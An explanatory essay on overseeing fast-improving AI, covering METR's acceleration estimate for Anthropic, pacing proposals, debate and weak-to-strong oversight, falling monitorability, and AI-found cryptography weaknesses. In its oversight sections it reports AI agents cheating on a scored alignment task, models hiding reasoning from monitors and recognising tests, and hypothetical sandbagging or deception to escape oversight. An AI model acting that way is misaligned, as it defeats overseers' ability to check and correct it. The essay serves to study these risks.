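Better evidence will take years, because the students who have relied on AI throughout their training have not yet become referees. By the time a shortage of referees is visible, it will be hard to fix. If 4% of a field's referees retired each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be gone in ten years. *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (Maggi, 2026) describes a "dark age" in which scientific output rises spectacularly at first while independent human work declines. During that rise, measures of output would not reveal the decline.

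Departments could require students to solve problems without AI and examine them orally, as Etingof and Gerovitch suggest for graduate education. The anonymous student doubts that preserving independent problem-solving in graduate school will be enough. Students who expect to use AI for the rest of their careers may treat the years without it as a formality, and Guo's rule would give them no credit for the results.

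The student has decided to leave academia after the doctorate because of what the work would become, not because of job security or AI's superior ability. Tao hopes for a "Math 2.0" in which AI tools sustain the mathematical community, but the student went into mathematics to discover things and doesn't want to spend a career organising and interpreting what machines have found. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo urges tenured colleagues to read the letter because many students think the same way. Mathematics might instead attract people who enjoy explaining and checking, but to do that well they would still need to spend years proving things themselves, which may be the part they like least.

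## The same choices for advanced AI

Mathematicians may have years to find out whether their students are still learning to judge proofs. The companies that build the most capable AI systems may have much less time to learn to oversee them, because they already use each system to help build the next.

More capable AI systems could help people cure diseases or produce cheap energy. They could also do great harm if they pursued goals their developers didn't intend and nobody noticed in time. Companies and governments can slow down, adapt, or rely on systems whose work nobody can fully judge. The wisest choice depends partly on how fast the systems are improving.

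### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best public evidence on that speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

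The main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI cannot yet do the most important parts of model training by itself.

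Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say how far they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An outside evaluator's estimate is still worth more than a company's own, but people who haven't seen the evidence have to trust METR's judgement.

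Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if an Anthropic model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which no model is close to doing. It is also met if Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the earlier pace. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

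On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

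Allowing for expectations makes sense, because a benchmark score shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't assess the decision without the forecasts, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind.

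The data were hard to interpret even for people who could see them. In August, Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold on 15 July. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

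Faster progress also makes every review go out of date sooner. METR published this review 16 weeks after the date it covers. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, they advanced as much in those 16 weeks as they used to in 32. To keep its reviews as current as before, METR would have to finish them in half the time.

### What a limit on AI progress would have to measure

Slowing AI development is often called pacing, and it doesn't have to mean stopping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. The length of the wait would depend on progress in oversight rather than a fixed schedule.

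Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He argues that, with alignment still uncertain, people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, where AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He also published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, one of the measures Pachocki wants to use.

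Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of ¼, its loss is −ln(¼), or about 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives its perplexity, 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of ½ has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies might agree not to train models to a perplexity below 3 until they could reliably detect a model that was deceiving them.

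Loss has advantages as a measure. A company can calculate it for any model as soon as pretraining ends, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong the model will be at that point. Benchmarks are less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model solves 98% of a benchmark's tasks, even a far better model can gain only two more percentage points.

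Kaplan also thinks that a limit based on loss would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. A company at the limit could therefore stop pretraining, put all its effort into reinforcement learning, and keep improving its models while their loss stayed the same. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

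An alternative is to limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models, which requires a definition of "improve". In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to supply one. They want a definition that slows progress when companies obey it, that companies can't evade by relabelling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They also want companies to be able to spend the rest of their computing power on safety research and on serving customers, partly because outside access to models spreads information and power. This rules out counting everything a company does, although that would meet the first three requirements. When in doubt, they would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up AI.

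A limit on computing power would depend on how a company divides that power between safety and capabilities, so someone would have to check the figures. METR had planned to do this at Anthropic, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

A company can also make progress without more computing power. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a company that froze its computing power for two years could then train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power at the start. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A limit that covered experiments as well as final training runs would therefore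 slow improvements in algorithms too.

### Racing, waiting and checking on rivals

The main argument for pacing is that developing oversight takes time that companies won't otherwise have. Researchers have to find a method, test it on a system that might be trying to defeat it, and fix what goes wrong. If systems are several generations ahead by then, the method may no longer work. Mowshowitz, who gives the starkest version of the argument, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and that, if it arrives this quickly, it will probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks this is less likely could still want more time, because the loss would be permanent.

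Besides delaying cures and other benefits, pacing could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, which is harder to oversee than steady progress. This could happen if companies stopped training larger models for two years but kept buying chips, then used them all when the limit ended. Tying the limit to milestones would help a little, because the jump would come only after oversight had improved, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

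The most common objection to slowing down is competition. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted that call with METR's finding. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful. Anthropic's policy recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry than the company adopts for itself, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

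Whether companies can escape this depends on how much they fear an accident. When two laboratories race to announce a theorem, each does better by announcing at once, whatever the other does. But a laboratory that builds a dangerous system may itself be harmed by it. Suppose two companies each get 4 points if both pace themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because the danger reduces the value of winning, and the other gets 0. Each company then does best by doing whatever its rival does. If *q* is the chance that the rival paces itself, pacing earns 4*q* points on average and racing earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so pacing is better when *q* is more than ⅔.

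Reliable measurement is very valuable here because a company that is 60% sure its rival will keep to the limit will race, while a company with the same goals that is 70% sure will wait. Publishing loss curves helps a little. Some of the information that would reassure a rival would also help it compete, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. A trusted inspector could see that information and report only whether the company had kept to the limit.

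Inspection is harder between countries. Large data centres use so much electricity that governments could probably find most of them, but an improved algorithm can fit on a laptop. METR spent eleven weeks inside a company that was cooperating and still couldn't rule out an acceleration factor of 1.3 or 3. With measurements that imprecise, governments couldn't enforce a treaty that limited acceleration to a factor of 2. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to enforce, although it would restrict progress less directly. Governments that distrust each other might still accept it, because each could check the other without seeing its algorithms.

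A government might also reason that it can't let a rival state build the most capable systems first. This is a good argument if the winner can control what it has built. If neither side could control such a system, being first would not protect the winner, and both would have reason to wait.

### Debate, prover-verifier training and weak-to-strong training

Even if companies gain time by pacing themselves, somebody has to use it to develop better methods of scalable oversight.

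In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a less capable judge decides who has won. Suppose one system says a 10,000-line program is safe, and the other points to line 4,120 and explains how a thief could exploit it. A judge who could never have found the flaw may be able to check that one line. Training rewards whichever system persuades the judge, so the systems should learn to tell the truth if lies are easier to expose than to defend.

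A debate also spares the judge from checking most of an argument. Suppose an argument has six steps, with ten possible replies at each. It then has a million branches, but the judge follows only one, because each debater chooses the reply that damages its opponent most. The 2018 paper shows that, with perfect debaters, a judge could in principle settle a far larger class of problems this way than by checking a single short proof.

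A dishonest debater can make an argument of a hundred plausible steps with a mistake in one of them, and an imperfect opponent may know the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a possible solution. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones and a second estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second doesn't have to find the exact mistake. The paper's guarantee requires that the argument not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

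In early experiments, debate worked best when the judge lacked information. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debate on more kinds of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again helped when only the debaters could see the text. Results were mixed for mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters.

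Prover-verifier training is meant to make a capable system's work easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used it on school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then rewarded a larger model, the prover, for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted. At other times they rewarded the prover for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and used these to train the verifier again. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for correctness became easier for people to check in a limited time. However, a prover trained only to be right solved more problems.

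With weak-to-strong training, the overseer doesn't check the stronger system's work at all. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked what happens if a capable model learns from a teacher that makes mistakes. A weak model labels the examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − teacher's score)

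If the teacher scores 60% and the student scores 72%, but the student would have scored 80% if trained on correct labels, it has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60% of the gap. A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot from pretraining. It may only need to learn from the labels which task to do, and it can't easily learn the teacher's random mistakes because they follow no simple rule. With GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the teacher, the best method closed nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks. It closed much less when the student had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

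### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

These experiments show that oversight can work across some gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to work out how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to get past the overseer, and gave each a rating like a chess player's. With such ratings, a player 400 points ahead wins about 10 games out of 11.

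They had AI models of different abilities play four games against one another. They then estimated how often overseers would succeed against a system 400 points above them in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win a debate against a system defending a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is hiding their role | 13.5% |
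| Backdoor code | Find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Oversee a stronger system in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The estimates already assume that people can use a chain of overseers, first making sure that a slightly stronger system is trustworthy and then using it to oversee a stronger one. This helps only so much, because adding systems to the chain makes each step safer but also adds steps that can fail. Suppose that catching a trick is easier than hiding one, and that this gives any overseer an advantage worth 400 points. An overseer would then succeed half the time against a system 400 points stronger. With one system halfway between them, the overseer in each contest has a 200-point advantage, and the probability of winning is 76% for each contest and 58% for both. With three systems evenly spaced between them, the probability of winning each contest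 rises to 85%, but there are four to win, so the probability of winning them all is 52%.

An overseer with only a 10% chance of finding each hidden flaw can still be useful. If a system hides a flaw in each of 20 programs, and the chances are independent, the overseer will find at least one with a probability of about 88%. The developers could then stop using the system. But if the first flaw is enough to let the system escape their control, the overseer has only a 10% chance of finding it beforehand.

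The percentages come from particular games and models, so nobody should apply them directly to a company's safeguards. Engels and colleagues also found that success became less common as the system became stronger, so a method that works for this year's models needs testing again on next year's.

### Why success with known answers may not carry over

The researchers in all of these experiments chose questions from a test with an answer key, so they could count how often a judge was right. That is a sensible way to start, but the people who need scalable oversight won't have an answer key.

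Without an answer key, it is hard to know when a method has stopped working. Suppose researchers plant 100 flaws in a set of programs and an overseer finds 90, so they know it missed ten. If the overseer then finds 90 flaws in programs written by a more capable system, it could have missed ten or a thousand. Its results on the planted flaws are a poor guide if the system makes mistakes that the researchers didn't think to plant.

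The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment also had a disadvantage that was easy to fix. They hadn't read the story, but they could understand the sentences debaters quoted from it. A person judging a plan based on unfamiliar physics may read every page and still lack the concepts to follow it. Quoting the plan won't help them, and teaching them the concepts might take months.

Weak-to-strong training has a different problem. Many of GPT-2's mistakes have no pattern that GPT-4 can detect, but people's mistakes follow patterns that a capable model can learn from human writing. For example, people prefer confident answers and overlook risks they have never seen. The model might learn to give the answer that a person would approve of instead of the true one, and it would still score very well because people would be doing the scoring.

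Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Researchers can make tests more realistic, and they can deliberately train models to have hidden goals to see whether overseers find them. Both methods help, but they still rely on people to imagine what a more capable system might try.

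### Having AI systems do the alignment research

If AI systems speed up the work of building AI, they could speed up alignment research too. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when it announced that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The plan is appealing because there are few human alignment researchers, and thousands of copies of a model could work on the problem day and night. Every improvement in the models would also improve the research, so oversight might keep up without anyone having to slow down.

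In a 2026 experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. Both models were small and open. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between teacher and student. The agents closed 97% in another five days, for about $18,000. Their best methods worked well on new mathematics problems and about half as well on coding. But when Anthropic tried the most effective method on one of its own full-sized models, it made no significant difference.

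Some of the agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student use it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to be judging and read the results. The researchers were able to catch and exclude these attempts because the problem had a score, the shortcuts were simple, and people understood what an honest solution looks like.

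Other parts of alignment research are harder to score. If an AI system invents a better lie detector, people can test it on models they have trained to lie. But if the system argues that a training method will still work on models far more capable than any that exist, people can't test that claim yet. They have to judge the argument, which may be as hard to understand as the systems it describes. A convincing argument could be false because the AI system made an honest mistake or because it was deceiving people to help its successor escape oversight.

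Sabotage would be especially hard to detect if it were spread thinly. The *Risk Report* discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would secretly do slightly worse work across many tasks. If a model made each of its safety experiments 10% less informative, no single result would look suspicious, because experiments often disappoint, but the whole programme would fall steadily further behind. The report argues that catastrophic harm from this is likely to be mitigated if the sandbagging comes from kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

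Supporters of the plan can reply that nobody proposes handing over everything at once. People can check a sample of the work carefully, give the same question to models from different companies, and start with research whose results can be clearly scored. These precautions would make the plan much safer, but they work best where people can already judge the research. The remaining risk therefore lies in the arguments about future systems, which companies will need most if they keep accelerating. Slowing development would give people longer to understand those arguments before relying on them.

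### How much of the safety comes from weak models

Companies already rely on systems that nobody can fully check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. Roughly, the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most other cases. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report includes a review of its argument by Claude.

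In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

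The reason matters because it will stop holding as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable of carrying out a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 40. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could keep the same safeguards and training while its models became 50 times as dangerous. A company that improves its models twice as fast will reach that point sooner.

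To keep the risk at 1 in 2,000, Anthropic would have to make its safeguards fail only 1% of the time, or become much surer of its models' goals. Recent evidence suggests that one important safeguard, monitoring, is getting weaker. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often have a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and block anything that looks dangerous.

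In its tests of unreleased models, the institute has tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing down reasoning that a monitor could read, and that can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to do so.

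Nobody has shown that these models are using this ability to hide dangerous plans. But if the monitors in the example above failed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the risk from the later model would rise from 1 in 40 to 1 in 25. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company waiting for its monitoring to reach a milestone would immediately face a longer wait, because its researchers would first have to reverse the decline in monitoring.

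## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Companies that monitor AI agents have nothing as dependable as Lean's kernel. Mathematics and advanced AI differ in at least six other ways, but a difference weakens the comparison only if it changes how a backlog leads people to slow down, adapt or rely on unchecked work. The table gives the usual view of each difference, though several entries are too simple.

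| Feature | AI mathematics | Advanced AI | Overseeing advanced AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | A kernel checks every step | None for most work | Harder |
| Stating the goal | Often takes a few lines | Nobody can define "safe" in code | Harder |
| Effect on the world | None until somebody uses the proof | An agent acts as it works | Harder |
| Producer's intentions | Don't affect whether a proof is valid | Affect what the system does unwatched | Harder |
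| Undoing mistakes | Authors withdraw the paper | Sometimes impossible | Harder |
| Time to check | Months or years | Sometimes seconds | Harder |
| Control of the pace | AI companies | AI companies and governments | Perhaps easier |

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software is the best place to look for a sound checker outside mathematics, because a program is as precise as a theorem. In formal verification, people use a proof assistant to prove that a program has a stated property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years,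 which made them impractical for most software.

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion lines. Nobody could read that much, but a proof assistant's kernel can check it.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of strange inputs and waiting for a crash. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these entry points. The proofs establish that the compiled program always exits normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing an assertion, a check that a programmer wrote into the code.

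The proofs cover every possible input below the project's limit of 64 megabytes, which no amount of testing could do. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, and a computer that tried a million a second would get through about 32 trillion in a year.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers about two entry points per library. Code that these test programs never call could still crash.
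- It covers inputs under 64 megabytes, and many video files are larger.
- It assumes a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other processors, which run different instructions.
- The test programs do one thing at a time, while many real programs do several at once.
- It rules out crashes and similar failures, but not wrong answers.

Some of these limits may be temporary. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors. These processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more widely used.

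The last limit is that a proof covers only the rules somebody has written down, and a bigger computer or a better model of the processor won't remove it. Suppose a program that should check passwords accepts every password but never crashes. It satisfies the no-crash property for inputs of any size. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of mistake a logic bug, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools usually miss logic bugs because nothing visibly fails. A kernel could check a proof that the program accepts only the right password, but somebody would have to write that rule first. They would then need another rule for what happens after ten wrong guesses, and another for people who forget their password.

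Whether software is safe to deploy also depends on things outside the code, such as who uses it and what it can control. A hospital's prescription software could be proven never to crash and still recommend ten times the right dose. Similarly, a proof that the program running an AI model never crashes would not show what the model will do.

The project still makes one part of overseeing advanced AI easier. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. If they proved that the sandbox had no memory errors, they would know that the agent had fewer ways out without having to understand the agent itself.

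### Goals that take more than a few lines

A kernel is useful only after somebody has stated what to prove. This can be hard even in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, but the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the same difficulty in software. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude translate one of the company's software toolkits into Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real but deny that such exercises show that code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes describing the code and its purpose. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if the job needs experts, but their point matches mathematicians' experience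 with Lean.

Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a more hopeful case, in which an AI system translates material from Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, into Lean. A person defines once what counts as a correct translation, and a machine checks every translation against that definition, so human effort stays the same however much the AI system translates. Theorem reports that this was 350 times as fast as verifying the work manually.

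How far this approach extends depends on how repetitive the work is. Suppose a general rule takes 20 days to write and a person needs half a day to check one result by hand. For 1,000 results of the same kind, the rule saves 480 days. If each of the 1,000 results needs its own rule, writing the rules takes 20,000 days, while checking by hand takes only 500. Much routine programming resembles the first case, but deciding whether to build an unprecedented fusion plant does not.

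Park writes that when a bridge collapses, the question is always what the model left out, never whether its certificate was valid. That is a little too strong, since engineers do make arithmetic mistakes, but a kernel would catch those mistakes and not what the model left out.

Engineers can use physical tests to find what their calculations omit, an option pure mathematicians usually lack. Loading a scale model of a bridge until it breaks, for example, may reveal a problem that nobody had thought to include. In this respect, overseeing AI-designed objects can be easier than overseeing proofs. But experiments are slow, and a few years of testing may never produce the rare combination of events that would destroy a power plant.

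### Can a proof do harm?

A proof can do harm even though it doesn't open a valve or move money. Cryptography, the mathematics of secure communication, provided an example in late 2026.

Public-key encryption, which keeps messages and web browsing private, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant but seems to need far longer to recover them from the product. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that assumptions about how hard such problems are to solve are shaky and that AI might prove them wrong. An AI system that did so would only have done mathematics, but people who learned the method could use it to read private messages.

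On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

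The qualities that mathematicians normally want in a proof make a result like this more dangerous. If a kernel accepts the proof, thieves know they can depend on the result, and a clear explanation lets more of them use it. Overseers therefore have to decide who may read the work as well as whether it is right.

The US government also tried to slow the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three AI companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

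VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had paused. The next day, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cited two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and it cites an argument against slowing such research.

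That argument comes from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) wants laboratories to disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that defenders have time to respond, but not to make fewer discoveries. She argues that people can trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

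Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group could presumably do the same, which supports her second point. It is less clear how soon that could happen, because few groups have comparable models and computing power.

Her argument also depends on what the research is for, because finding a weakness in encryption can help defenders. Suppose defenders need 24 months to switch to new encryption, and a hostile state would take 30 months to find a weakness in the old one. If a friendly laboratory finds the weakness today and warns them, defenders can finish switching six months before the hostile state finds it. If no friendly laboratory looks for it, defenders may not start until after the first attack, which would give the attackers about two years to exploit it.

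But once everyone has started switching, turning the same weakness into a practical attack adds little to the warning and gives spies more to steal. The NSA has a good case for pausing that work, but a much weaker one for pausing all AI research on cryptography, because researchers also need to check the new standards for weaknesses before everybody depends on them.

### Judging an answer and judging conduct

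Dangerous proofs make mathematics more like the rest of AI, but a proof does harm only if someone uses it. An AI agent can do harm itself while producing an answer that looks good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

Suppose an agent asked to prove a theorem breaks into a rival laboratory's computer and copies a proof. The kernel will correctly accept the stolen proof because it is valid. To discover the theft, an overseer would have to examine the agent's actions, including those that left no trace in its answer.

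Intentions also affect how useful it is to check a sample. Suppose an honest but careless system makes a mistake in 1% of its actions. An overseer who inspects 200 of them at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. Now suppose another system behaves perfectly in all but one of 10,000 actions, and does something harmful in that one, when it has the most to gain. The same overseer has a 2% chance of finding it. If the system can tell which actions the overseer will inspect, the chance may be close to zero.

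Mathematicians have partly avoided this problem. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof exported it as inert data, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust Claude.

A company could make other AI work more like mathematics by letting a system write a plan but not carry it out, and having people review the plan before anyone acts on it. In Amit Sahai's fusion plant, for example, robots don't start building until people approve. But the plan could still contain a hidden flaw, and the company would lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive. An agent that had to wait an hour for approval before each of 50 steps would spend more than two days waiting.

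### Mistakes, time and control of the pace

Withdrawing a false theorem is usually easy, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous true one after other people have learned it. For example, switching to better encryption won't protect old messages that somebody has already recorded and later learns how to decrypt. Many AI mistakes, however, are easy to undo. A company can restore yesterday's version of a program or refund a wrong payment. The danger depends on what the system can affect, and an overseer can reduce it by keeping backups or withholding access to anything irreplaceable.

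Mathematicians have usually had plenty of time to check proofs. According to Anthropic's history of Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Ten years later, Jan Bergstra proposed translating it into a form that computers could check, and Kevin Buzzard's community project to do so in Lean began only in 2024. The delay was harmless because nothing dangerous depended on the theorem.

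Loh compares AI to a car, which people can safely drive faster than they can run, but not faster than they can steer. A mathematician can put an unread proof aside for a year without losing control of anything, but a bank that stops watching its trading agent for a year may lose all its money. Designs, forecasts and scientific papers are more like proofs, because people can wait to use them. So the shortage of time is a problem mainly with systems that act, and with results like the cryptography findings that set a deadline for everyone.

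Control of the pace is the one feature in the table that may favour overseers of advanced AI. More than 7,000 people signed the Fields medallists' declaration, and OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts less than a month later. If Reuters is right, the NSA privately asked three companies to pause some of their most sensitive research, and they did. VandeHei says that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime".

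A request to several companies also weakens one reason for racing, since each has less cause to fear that the others will publish first. But the NSA has no authority over foreign laboratories. And outsiders can't judge whether its reviews are any good, because it conducts them in secret and most public information about them comes from unnamed sources.

Governments may not be willing to do the same for AI in general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies handle code-breaking research, but called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who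 would enforce them. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of many encryption programs but eventually failed.

### The illustration and the forecast

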